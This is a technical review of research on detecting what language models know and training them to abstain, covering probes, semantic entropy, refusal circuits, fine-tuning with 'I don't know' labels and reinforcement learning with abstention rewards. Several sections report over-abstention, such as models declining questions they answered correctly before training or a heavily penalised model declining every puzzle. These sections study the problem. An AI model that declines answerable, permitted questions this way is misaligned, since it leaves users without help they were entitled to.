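A probe could succeed by recognizing questions that are hard in general, without detecting what a particular model knows. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues checked this with classifiers that saw only the text of the question. For five of the six models, these classifiers beat the probe on trivia, which suggests that much of the probe's success there reflects general difficulty. But the probe usually beat the classifiers on other factual topics, so it seems to detect something about the model as well. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) includes a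 similar check. Before the model had written any code, the probe predicted whether the program would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for a prediction based on prompt length.

Some of the models in the trivia study occasionally replied "I don't know" without being invited to. The questions that got this reply had lower probe scores than those the models tried to answer and got wrong. The researchers had counted "I don't know" replies as wrong answers when they fitted the probe, which may explain part of the difference.

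### Whether the signals carry over to specialist fields

A hospital that fits a probe on trivia needs it to work on drug interactions. Tests on new kinds of questions give mixed results.

| Estimator | Fitted on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(IK), Kadavath and colleagues | Trivia | Trivia | 0.864 |
| | Trivia | Python programming | 0.687 |
| | Trivia | Maths word problems | 0.624 |
| Probe on Llama 3.3 70B, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | Trivia | Trivia | 0.826 |
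| | Trivia | Which country a city is in | 0.880 |
| | Trivia | Olympic gold medals | 0.770 |
| | Trivia | Maths word problems | 0.499 |

The probe generalises well between kinds of factual recall but not at all to maths word problems. This is mildly encouraging for questions about drug facts, but less so for legal or clinical questions that need several steps of reasoning.

Earlier work had found that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons, its smallest computing units, could predict its errors on general-knowledge questions. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) fitted classifiers that used such neurons to predict errors in six areas, including case law, finance and school science, and tested each classifier in all six. The average AUROC was 0.783 within an area and 0.563 across areas. Classifiers fitted on case law reached 0.796 on new case-law questions, so there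 was a usable signal in law, but finding it required fitting a classifier on case law itself.

The tasks also differed between subject areas. The law questions asked which holding matched a case, while the finance questions asked whether a sentence was positive or negative about a company. The change of task may have contributed as much to the poor transfer as the change of subject. All five models were also small.

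Semantic entropy has the advantage that it does not need training questions. A probe that Farquhar and colleagues included for comparison did worse when its training questions came from a different set than its test questions. One of their five question sets was BioASQ, which covers the life sciences. When asked repeatedly what the protein STARD10 does, Llama 2 gave a different function each time, and semantic entropy correctly flagged the answer.

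The evidence for the other two signals is less specific. Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration on MMLU, a set of exam questions that includes medicine and law, but they plotted all the subjects together in a single curve. Kumaran found the same bias in stated confidence on graduate-level and frontier-level questions as on general-knowledge questions.

An estimator that ranks answers equally well in two fields still can't safely use the same cut-off in both if the model is wrong more often in one of them. Suppose it flags 70% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones in every field. If 20% of the model's trivia answers are wrong, about 9% of the unflagged ones will be wrong. If 60% of its answers about rare drugs are wrong, 36% of the unflagged ones will be wrong.

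### A consistent misconception looks like knowledge

Like Kalai and colleagues' consistency check, semantic entropy misses errors that a model repeats. If a model is asked ten times whether the patient can combine her two drugs and wrongly says yes every time, its semantic entropy is zero, the same as if it had correctly said no every time.

Every method based on repeated answers can miss errors that a model makes consistently. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) points out that semantic entropy depends only on the model's own distribution of answers. The calculation doesn't compare those answers with the facts, so a hundred samples would be no better than ten for catching these errors. Farquhar and colleagues state that their semantic entropy method doesn't cover errors a model has consistently learned from its training data.

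Rewording the question may expose some of these errors, since Calderon and colleagues found that models can recall a fact in one wording and miss it in another. But rewording won't help if the model has learned a false general rule that it applies however the question is worded. Token probabilities and P(True) can fail too, because the misconception that produces the wrong answer can also make the model rate that answer as true.

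A probe might do better, because its training labels come from an answer key. But it could detect misconceptions only if they produced different activations from real knowledge and the training data included examples labeled as incorrect. In a specialist field, finding those examples means paying experts.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that chance errors were a large part of the problem in the models they tested, because semantic entropy beat a probe that could in principle detect other kinds of error too. That is reasonable evidence about general questions and older models, but it doesn't show what share of errors about rare drugs are consistent rather than chance errors.

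### How a model comes to answer or decline

A signal of what a model knows is useful only if it affects what the model writes. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found one that does. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many features, each active on only a small share of inputs. In Google's Gemma 2 models, some features became active when the model read names it could recall facts about, such as LeBron James, and others when it read unfamiliar names, such as the invented player Wilson Brown. The same features worked for athletes, films, cities and songs.

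When the researchers then boosted the "unknown" feature, the smaller Gemma model declined almost all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Boosting the "known" feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown. The researchers had found these features in the version of the model that had only been pretrained, yet the features controlled refusals in the chat version. Later training therefore seems to have linked "I don't know" to a familiarity signal that the model already had.

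In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced the mechanism that leads Claude 3.5 Haiku to decline questions about unfamiliar names. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something, and a familiar name activates "known answer" features that suppress them. The model answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but it apologises and declines when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model named a sport for Batkin.

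This mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. His name had partly activated the "known answer" features. The drug question could go wrong in the same way, since a model may recognise both brivudine and capecitabine but have no information on how they interact. But the evidence comes from a few prompts, and the researchers had to change the features' strength a great deal to get clear effects. Boosting the "unknown name" features didn't stop the model from answering about Jordan.

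Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a model that influence whether it answers or declines. They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable ones either had no definite answer or came with a text that lacked the necessary information. Just before each reply began, they compared the model's score for the most likely token that would start an answer with its score for the most likely token that would start an "I don't know". In 97.6% of cases, the higher score correctly predicted whether the model would answer or decline.

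This margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811, but it still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable ones (11% to 41% across models). The models had information that should have made them decline, but it was often too weak to change the reply.

To find the parts responsible, the researchers gave each component an adjustable gate and tuned all the gates together to widen the difference between answerable and unanswerable questions. They then added pressure to open every gate and, separately, to close every gate. The components whose gates resisted this pressure made up the circuit, a median of 5.2% of all components. Components that promote answering tend to act in earlier layers than those that promote abstaining, which often fail to reverse the earlier effect.

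The researchers then amplified each group by up to three times:

| Components amplified | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 32% |
| Those that favour abstaining | 20% | 42% |
| Those that favour answering | 42% | 21% |

Either change reduces one error by increasing the other. Even with the abstaining components amplified a thousandfold, models still answered many unanswerable questions. Removing the components that favour answering made models answer unanswerable questions more often, and the margin then distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions much less accurately. Those components evidently carry information about whether a question is answerable, so "favour answering" is too simple a description.

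A small classifier using the circuit's activity was 12.2 percentage points more accurate at judging answerability than the model's own margin, so the model's reply doesn't use all the information available inside it. Semantic entropy was barely better than chance on this task, with an average AUROC of about 0.53. Nguyen and colleagues tested only whether models could tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, and didn't examine wrong answers to answerable questions, such as the patient's.

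Kumaran's experiments on Gemma 4 used general-knowledge questions with known answers. Immediately after the model answered, a probe on its activations predicted, with an AUROC of 0.94, whether it would later stand by the answer. A probe for whether the answer was correct reached only 0.66, and the two probes relied on almost unrelated patterns. Shifting the activations along a direction linked to stated confidence changed how often the model declined. Training that acts mainly on a model's readiness to stand by its answers could therefore make it more cautious without making it much better at choosing which questions to decline.

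## Fine-tuning experiments with "I don't know" examples and tokens

The most direct way to teach a model to abstain is to include "I don't know" replies in the supervised fine-tuning examples. The hard part is choosing which questions get them, because the model learns to withhold knowledge if they are attached to questions it can answer, and it learns to guess if the examples give full answers to questions it can't.

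### Relabelling the questions a model fails

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, gave an early recipe:

1. Ask the model every question in a training set once.
2. Compare its answers with the answer key, and separate the questions it got right from those it got wrong.
3. Write a training example for each question, consisting of the question, the correct answer and a closing phrase. The phrase is "I am sure" if the model was right and "I am unsure" if it was wrong.
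4. Fine-tune the model on these examples.

The resulting model gives users an answer followed by "I am unsure", which is a hedge, although the researchers count it as declining. They also tried replacing the answer with the expression of doubt, as most later experiments do. Unlike the main version, replacement doesn't train the model on correct answers it didn't know. Studies cited by Wen and colleagues suggest that such training encourages hallucination.

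Zhang and colleagues tested three models, now mainly of historical interest, with 3 to 13 billion parameters on nine datasets. Their main measure, average precision, ranks answers by confidence and averages the share that are correct at successive cut-offs. It reaches 100% when every right answer ranks above every wrong one. On the MMLU exam questions, the largest model scored 68.9% with their method in subjects it had trained on, compared with 51.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. In new subjects the figures were 77.4% and 67.4%. The smallest model scored about 25% either way, roughly what guessing among four options would give.

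The models fine-tuned to decline also declined 87 to 99% of questions that involved invented concepts or contradicted common sense, while models with ordinary fine-tuning declined 1 to 35%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that declining is a general skill. But those questions have no answer, so they don't test whether a model declines questions that have an answer it doesn't know.

Asking each question once is also a crude test, because a lucky guess counts as knowledge. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) sampled ten answers to each of 8,000 trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. The simplest version of its method trains the model to reply "I don't know" to a question if too few of the ten answers are right. A second version puts a confidence level, such as "I'm about 90% confident", in front of the answers that are kept. A third uses all ten samples as training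 examples and changes only the wrong ones to "I don't know", so the mix of replies for each question reflects how often the model was right. The paper also proposed measuring over-abstention directly, as the share of questions that the model answered correctly before training and declines afterwards.

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, also sampled ten answers per question, but in their main dataset a question counts as known only if all ten are right. Llama 2 7B met that standard on 45% of the test questions. They fine-tuned it on labels based on its own answers and, for comparison, on labels based on the answers of two other models of the same size.

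| Source of the labels | Right answers | Wrong answers | Declined, known | Declined, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 itself | 28.6% | 6.0% | 19.2% | 46.2% |
| Mistral | 18.4% | 3.3% | 27.7% | 50.7% |
| Baichuan 2 | 8.9% | 1.7% | 36.4% | 53.1% |

Even with its own labels, the model declined about 43% of the questions it had previously answered correctly ten times out of ten. This figure understates the over-abstention, because a question it had answered correctly nine times out of ten counts as unknown, so declining it counts as a success. Under the scoring rule, declining at 90% confidence makes sense only if the error penalty L is above 9.

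The other two rows help show whether the model learns about itself or only learns what hard questions look like. If it only learned what hard questions look like, another model's labels should work about as well, but they worked much worse. The comparison is confounded, however, because the sets with another model's labels also contained more "I don't know" examples, which would make any model decline more.

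Cheng and colleagues' results also show that it is easier to get a model to decline questions about invented subjects than trivia questions it can't answer. When prompted to say "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, the original model declined 92% of questions about invented subjects but only 54% of the trivia questions it didn't know. Fine-tuning raised these figures to 98% and 84%. Further training on pairs of better and worse replies recovered many of the correct answers lost in fine-tuning, raising correct answers to 39.3%, but proper abstentions fell to 38.6% of all questions.

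### Why the training over-abstains

*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) traces over-abstention to two conflicts in the training data.

The researchers use the term "static conflict" for similar questions that get opposite labels. Suppose a model correctly answers that a patient can take aciclovir with capecitabine but gets the brivudine question wrong. The first question keeps its answer and the second is labelled "I don't know". If the model's activations for the two questions are almost the same, training it to decline the second will tend to make it decline the first too. The researchers found that the two groups of MMLU questions overlapped heavily in Llama 3 8B, and many questions labelled "I don't know" were very close to one that kept its answer.

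A dynamic conflict arises because fine-tuning changes which questions the model can answer, while the labels stay the same. To measure this, Zhu and colleagues ran a rehearsal in which they fine-tuned the model only on questions it already answered well, then tested it again. On MMLU, the probability of the correct answer rose for 69% of the questions where it had been below one half. Standard training would still label all of these questions "I don't know". The figure overstates the problem somewhat, because it counts a rise from 20% to 25% even though the model is still unlikely to answer correctly. On TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, only 12 to 23% of the questions that started below one half improved.

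Their repair, called CRaFT, removes questions from the "I don't know" group if they improved in the rehearsal. It then considers how certain the model was, judging by how concentrated its probabilities were or how closely its ten answers agreed. It keeps the known questions with the highest certainty and the unknown ones with the lowest. The results for Llama 3 8B were:

| | MMLU: right | MMLU: wrong | MMLU: declined | TriviaQA: right | TriviaQA: wrong | TriviaQA: declined |
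|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.8% | 33.1% | about 0% | 66.8% | 33.2% | 0% |
| Standard relabelling | 63.9% | 21.6% | 14.5% | 45.4% | 13.2% | 41.4% |
| CRaFT | 53.3% | 9.6% | 37.1% | 43.5% | 10.9% | 45.6% |

Zhu and colleagues present CRaFT as a remedy for over-abstention, but on both sets the CRaFT model declines more questions and gets fewer right than the model with standard training. CRaFT does improve the choice of which questions to decline. On MMLU the model loses 10.6 points of right answers and avoids 12 points of wrong ones, which is worthwhile when L is above about 0.9.

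The claimed gain is in the Truthful Helpfulness Score, which rises from 20.4 to 34.0 on MMLU. The score is the percentage of right answers minus L times the percentage of wrong ones, where L is the original model's ratio of right answers to wrong ones. L is about 2 here, but only about 0.4 for Llama 2 7B on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, because the original model got just 29% right. The score therefore penalises errors least where the model is weakest, which is where a specialist user needs them penalised most.

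A model that declines questions at random scores zero on this scale. After training on TriviaQA, the repaired Llama 3 scored 0.4 on Natural Questions, so it had learned almost nothing about which new questions to decline. The original model scored 5.0 with only a prompt inviting it to say "I don't know".

Selecting by certainty can also miss specialist questions on which the model has a consistent misconception. The model's wrong answers look certain, so CRaFT is likely to drop these questions from the "I don't know" group, and the training does not address the misconception.

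### Training partial answers

A long reply can mix knowledge with guesswork, and declining all of it wastes the part that the model knows. Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues (2026), in *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)*, train models to give the reliable part and stop. They build each training reply in four steps:

1. The model drafts a reply, with four worked examples in its prompt.
2. A program splits the draft into fragments. In a biography, a fragment is a single factual statement. In a mathematical solution, it is a step that depends on the steps before it.
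3. A larger model, Llama 3 405B, checks the fragments against a reference answer or the person's Wikipedia article.
4. If the fragments are independent, the program deletes the wrong ones. If they depend on each other, it cuts the draft at the first mistake and writes "Unsure from here".

One training question is what fraction of a rectangle a triangle with the same base and height occupies. A cautious training reply shows how to get the triangle's area, 20 square units, followed by "Unsure from here". A bolder reply continues to the answer, one half.

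A threshold controls how cautious the model is. The researchers sampled five drafts per question and ranked them by the share of correct fragments. Building the training replies from a lower-ranked draft produces a more cautious model. They used only the top three drafts, because training on the other two could produce a model that said almost nothing and got little of it right. Each threshold setting requires fine-tuning a separate model.

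Franzmeyer and colleagues measure correctness, the share of fragments in a response that are right, and completeness, the number of right fragments divided by the number a full answer needs. They trained one Llama 3 70B model on biographies, mathematics, medicine and coding together, using the most cautious setting. Its correctness averaged 87%, compared with 51% after standard fine-tuning, but its completeness averaged 25%, about half that of standard fine-tuning.

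The preprint version, *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025), has results for each domain. They combine correctness and completeness in an F1 score, which is their harmonic mean and reaches 1 for a perfect reply. One comparison method cuts fragments from the end of replies at random, and another follows Cheng and colleagues in either answering fully or declining altogether. For Llama 3 70B, the scores were:

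| Domain | Right fragments before fine-tuning | Standard fine-tuning | Random cutting | Answer fully or decline | HALT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 31% | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Competition mathematics | 54% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Medical questions | 84% | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Coding | 59% | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.41 |

On medical questions, HALT scored no better than cutting replies at random. The model already got 84% of its medical fragments right, so there were few errors to remove, and every unnecessary cut made a reply less complete. The gain was clear only for biographies, many of them of little-known people. A set of questions on rare drug interactions might resemble the biographies more than the medical questions, but the experiments didn't include one.

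HALT does better when its answers are measured against what the untrained model could get right instead of what a full answer needs. On this measure it scores 0.68 for biographies, against 0.35 for standard fine-tuning, and 0.83 for coding, against 0.71. In medicine the two are still almost equal, at 0.88 and 0.87. A language model comparing whole replies side by side rated HALT's biographies above the base model's in 66% of decided cases, but its medical replies in only 45%.

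Cutting a reply off with "Unsure from here" is also safer than deleting independent statements, because it shows the patient that something is missing. After deletions, the training reply expresses doubt only if no correct statement is left, so a list of drugs to avoid with brivudine could lose capecitabine and still look complete. An alternative version of HALT, tested on mathematics, medicine and coding, keeps the doubtful fragments and marks them as uncertain, so readers get about as much content as after standard fine-tuning.

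### A token that stands for "I don't know"

Instead of writing example replies, Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, added a new token to the model's vocabulary and continued pretraining on ordinary text. Normally the training target at each position puts all the probability on the word that actually comes next. Whenever the model's favourite is a different word, their method moves a share s of the target to the new token:

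s = ½ × (1 − probability of the correct word / probability of the model's favourite word)

Here are some made-up probabilities for the sentence "Paris is the capital of".

| Probability of "France" | Probability of "Germany" | Share of the target moved (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.49 |

The factor of one half keeps the new token from becoming a better target than the correct word. When the model's top prediction is correct, as in the first row, training also penalises any probability on the new token. Without these two safeguards, the model learned to put most of its probability on "I don't know" everywhere, and the two smallest models broke down even with them.

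Cohen and colleagues call s an uncertainty factor, but it is largest when the model is confidently wrong, as in the third row. Their method therefore trains most strongly against the kind of error that CRaFT tends to leave out.

The method needs no question-and-answer data, since the text itself supplies the next word. This is also a weakness, because a model can predict a different word from the one in the text without getting a fact wrong. For example, "The patient felt" could continue with "better", "dizzy" or many other words. Cohen and colleagues suggest restricting the method to words such as names. When they tested summaries, they ignored the new token because it was likely to appear somewhere in a long text.

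The loss in recall, the share of all questions answered correctly, varied widely. With Mistral 7B on TriviaQA, recall stayed at 52.0% while precision, the share of given answers that were right, rose from 52.0% to 72.5%. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, precision rose from 35.5% to 78.1%, but recall fell from 35.5% to 20.5%. The model answered only about a quarter of the PopQA questions and gave two-fifths fewer right answers than before.

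A method based on semantic entropy gave almost the same recall on both sets, but the answers it let through were less often right, at about 69% on each. The trained token also doesn't require sampling several answers for each question.

### Stopping partway through the reasoning

For a model that reasons before answering, the start of a reply may be too early to decide whether to abstain. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning often recovers facts a model can't recall directly, so a model that abstains at once could miss answers it would have found. But waiting until the end to decide wastes computation when the reasoning has gone wrong.

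*Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) has the model reconsider at every token whether to abstain. In the paper's theory, a right final answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the model can end its reasoning at any point with a stop token that earns r. The rule is to stop as soon as the chance of a right final answer, given the question and the reasoning so far, falls below r, so r is the same as the correctness threshold t.

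If the estimated chance is always accurate, this rule scores at least as well on average as finishing every answer, because each time it stops, it receives r instead of continuing with an expected score below r. It also scores at least as well on average as applying the same threshold to the question alone. It can score worse than a rule that waits until a fixed later point, because reasoning that seems likely to fail sometimes recovers.

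In the experiments, a small probe reads the model's activations at each step and ends the reasoning when the estimated chance of a correct final answer falls too low. The model itself doesn't learn to write the stop token. The researchers trained the probe on complete solutions, labelling every position by whether the final answer was right. They tested two models on grade-school problems and on the much harder OlympiadBench.

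On the grade-school problems, declining 10% raised accuracy on the rest from just under 90% to 92%. Accuracy rose more on OlympiadBench, but the models solved far fewer problems overall. When Phi-3 declined 90% of the problems, it got 64% of the rest right, compared with 16% when it answered everything and 34% for the best competing method, so it solved 6.4% of all the problems instead of 16%. For Qwen2.5, accuracy rose from 43% to 91%, while the share of all problems solved fell from 43% to about 9%.

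Two of the competing methods relied on the model to judge whether it could answer, either by asking it or by fine-tuning it to produce an abstain token. Both often did no better than never abstaining. The probe still worked well when trained on one set of problems and tested on the other. However, both sets are mathematics, where a program can check the final answer, and the experiments didn't include factual questions in medicine or law.

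### Answer keys and snapshots

Almost all these methods need known answers to create their labels. Labeling trivia answers this way is cheap but imprecise. Cheng and colleagues checked whether the reply contained the text of the correct answer, which agrees with human judges about 90% of the time on TriviaQA and a little over 80% on Natural Questions. For rare drug interactions, a developer would have to pay pharmacists to write the answer key. Mistakes in the key would also be hard to notice, because the same key usually grades the finished model. If it wrongly listed brivudine as safe with capecitabine, training would reinforce the dangerous answer and the test would score it as correct.

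Zhang and colleagues also tried sorting the questions without an answer key. They asked the model each question ten times and applied the label "unsure" to the half of the questions whose answers varied most. The resulting models scored higher than those from the original method in 8 of 12 comparisons. But this method would label a question "sure" if the model consistently gave the same wrong answer.

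The labels also describe the model at one moment, and developers keep updating their models. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *SEAT*, fine-tuned two models on new facts and then asked them questions they had no way of answering. Both models could decline such questions beforehand. After ordinary fine-tuning, human judges found no proper abstentions at all. When asked whose death Kevin Farrell announced on April 21, 2025, the original Llama 3 said it had no information. One fine-tuned version replied "Ringo Starr's", although its new training data had nothing to do with the question. (The answer is Pope Francis.)

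R-Tuning, which Shen and colleagues included for comparison, preserved abstention on 0 to 19% of the questions. Their own method freezes most of the model's parameters. It also copies the new examples with invented names in place of the real ones, and penalises the model for responding to these copies differently than it did before. This kept abstention at 95 to 100% while the model still learned the new facts. So if a hospital taught its assistant the latest drug guidelines by ordinary fine-tuning, the assistant could lose its ability to say "I don't know", and the hospital wouldn't find out by testing it only on those guidelines.

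## Reinforcement learning experiments that reward abstention

Reinforcement learning avoids outdated "I don't know" labels by scoring new replies from the model at each step of training. If the model learns a drug interaction halfway through, its answers to that question start to earn points, and declining no longer helps its score. Developers still need an answer key to score the replies.

The experiments in this section give +1 for a right answer, −L for a wrong one, and 0 (or a small bonus or deduction) for "I don't know", instead of scoring replies only as right or not right. Several set L at 1, so the threshold for answering is 50%.

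### How training compares a group of replies

Most of these experiments use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek:

1. The model writes several replies to the same question, often eight.
2. A program or a second model scores each reply.
3. The program subtracts the group's average score from each reply's score and divides the result by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores are spread. The result is the reply's advantage.
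4. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and replies with a negative advantage less likely.

Developers often add a KL penalty, which costs the model points for moving away from its original behaviour.

Suppose a model answers the shingles patient's question eight times. It correctly says "No" twice, wrongly says "Yes" four times and says "I don't know" twice. If L is 1, its average score is −0.25.

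| Reply | Three-valued score | Advantage | Advantage if "I don't know" also scores −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" (2 replies) | +1 | +1.51 | +1.73 |
| "I don't know" (2 replies) | 0 | +0.30 | −0.58 |
| "Yes" (4 replies) | −1 | −0.90 | −0.58 |

With the three-valued reward, "I don't know" scores above the group's average, so training makes it more likely. The right answer gets a larger boost, so the same update also teaches the model some pharmacology. In the last column, training discourages "I don't know" as much as the potentially fatal answer.

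If the model had instead given five right answers, one wrong one and two abstentions, the average would be +0.5 and the advantage of abstaining would be −0.71. Training therefore encourages abstention on questions where wrong answers outnumber right ones and discourages it elsewhere, and nobody has to label the questions beforehand.

With this method, the model learns nothing from a group of replies that all earn the same score. If it answers "Yes" all eight times, each reply scores −1 and has an advantage of zero. The training can therefore fail to correct a consistent misconception, which semantic entropy also fails to detect.

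### Fewer wrong answers on factual questions

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with L at 1. They tested the models with and without retrieved documents in the prompt. These are Llama's results on CRAG, as shares of all questions:

| Training | With documents: right | wrong | declined | Without documents: right | wrong | declined |
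|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| Fine-tuning on "I don't know" labels | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% | 25.8% | 39.5% | 34.7% |
| Two-valued reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% |
| Three-valued reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |

With documents, the three-valued reward gave 3.7 points fewer right answers than the two-valued one, but 20.1 points fewer wrong ones. This is a good tradeoff when L is above about 0.2. Fine-tuning on labels gave fewer right answers and more wrong ones than the three-valued reward.

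CRAG also includes questions that name two possible answers, such as which of two things is larger. These most resemble the patient's yes-or-no question, and models are prone to guess on them. The three-valued reward cut wrong answers on these questions from 39.8% to 16.5%, and right answers rose from about 50% to 69%.

The models' judgement about when to decline carried over unevenly to other questions. On MuSiQue, whose questions take several steps to answer, Llama without documents declined about three-quarters of the questions, answered 8.2% correctly and 16.0% incorrectly, and would have scored higher by declining them all. On grade-school mathematics, the model declined only 2.7% of the problems and got 84.6% right, slightly more than before training. The model fine-tuned on "I don't know" labels declined 91.3% of the same problems, so it had learned to decline largely regardless of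 whether it could solve them.

Wei and colleagues also varied the score for abstaining. If a right answer scores +1, a wrong answer −1 and abstaining r, then answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the probability of being right is above (1 + r)/2.

| Score for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
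| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They recommend a score of 0 for abstaining because it gives the largest difference between right and wrong answers. But that measure gives no credit for abstaining, so it favours the model trained on the same assumption. If an abstention is worth half a point, the model trained with the +0.5 bonus scores higher, 51.6 to 49.2, and a hospital might well prefer it.

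Another variant gave a full point for declining any question that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. This lowered the difference between right and wrong answers from 37.2 to 32.7 points. The researchers attribute the drop to the fixed labels, which went out of date during training.

### Harsher penalties

A penalty of L = 1 is too low for a question about a fatal drug interaction. *Honesty over Accuracy* first examines penalties of up to 100 stated in the prompt, then penalties of up to 20 used in training.

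The prompting tests covered 11 leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the models almost never abstained, whatever the penalty. No model abstained on any of the 1,273 medical exam questions from MedQA, although the models got 6% to 36% of the answers wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model that gets 6% wrong averages about −5 points per question, while declining every question would score zero.

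In one case with a penalty of 5, DeepSeek-V3 noted that a salary problem was ambiguous and wrote that the safest reply was "I don't know". It then gave a wrong figure as its final answer.

GPQA's expert-level questions were a partial exception. GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.9% with no stated penalty to 20.8% at a penalty of 100, and DeepSeek-Chat's rose from 1.6% to 10.9%. The researchers conclude that prompts can't override training that rewards answering. The GPQA results suggest a weaker conclusion, that prompts had some effect on questions the models found hard, but far less than the penalties justified. All 11 models are now well out of date.

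The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. They trained one model at each of six penalties, using a form of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation and has no KL term. They call this training Reinforced Hesitation.

- **L = 0:** The model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong.
- **L = 1:** It declined about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones, and wrong answers fell to a few per cent.
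- **L = 10:** Abstention jumped to about 90% around step 80 of 312, then fell back to about 40%. More than 99% of the answers it still gave were right.
- **L = 20:** The model ended up declining everything.

The L = 20 model's refusal to answer any puzzles is better seen as a failure of training than as the conservative end of a range of useful behaviours, which is how the researchers describe it. When they scored the L = 10 model with a penalty of 20, it still averaged about 0.56 points per puzzle, so the L = 20 model could have earned far more than the zero it got.

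The L = 1 model could also solve many of the puzzles it had first declined. The researchers repeated each declined puzzle until the model answered, up to 64 attempts in all. Abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5% of puzzles and right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, so roughly four in five of the newly answered puzzles were right. Repeating a question is useful when someone can check the answer, but a patient who keeps asking until the assistant answers may not be able to tell whether the answer is wrong.

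### Medical exam questions and open-ended mathematics

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) varied the score for abstaining on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. Right answers scored 1 and wrong answers scored −1.

| Score for abstaining | Granite 2B: right | wrong | declined | Qwen3 4B: right | wrong | declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
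| −0.5 | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7.0% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 15.0% | 6.0% | 78.0% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% |
| +0.3 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |

The same reward produced very different behaviour in the two models. With an abstention reward of +0.3, Qwen still answered most questions, and about 18% of those answers were wrong, compared with 32.5% before training, when it answered every question. Granite's abstention rate rose from 7% to 78%. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but Granite's change is far too large to be chance.

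On open-ended mathematics problems, by contrast, Granite never abstained after reinforcement learning with a score of −0.25 for abstaining, and it got 34% of the problems wrong. Jha and colleagues attribute this to too little exploration. Before training, the model had replied "I don't know" to only about 0.03% of the problems, even when the prompt invited it to. At that rate, only about one in 400 groups of eight replies would contain an abstention, and GRPO can only reinforce replies the model produces.

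Their remedy was to fine-tune the model on "I don't know" examples before reinforcement learning. The model then abstained often, but its answers got worse:

| Training on mathematics | Right | Wrong | Declined | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 66.0% | 34.0% | 0% | 34% |
| After fine-tuning with random "I don't know" labels | 35.0% | 26.0% | 39.0% | 43% |
| After fine-tuning with labels on failed questions | 21.3% | 33.7% | 44.4% | 61% |

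Risk rose in this experiment, although good abstention should lower it. The researchers think that the fine-tuning contained too many "I don't know" examples and that the model never recovered its ability. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can make abstentions common enough to reinforce, but it provides no evidence that the model learned which problems to decline.

### Giving abstention more credit on harder questions

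In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that abstention should earn a higher reward on questions the model usually gets wrong and a lower one on those it usually gets right. They estimate difficulty from q, the share of attempted answers in the group that are right, and set the adjustment for abstaining to 1 − 2q.

Putting this value directly into the reward raises the group's average on hard questions, which lowers the advantage of the rare right answers. On AbstentionBench, this version reduced accuracy from 67.1% to 66.3%. TIAR therefore calculates the advantages from the ordinary rewards first, then adds 1 − 2q only to the abstentions' advantages.

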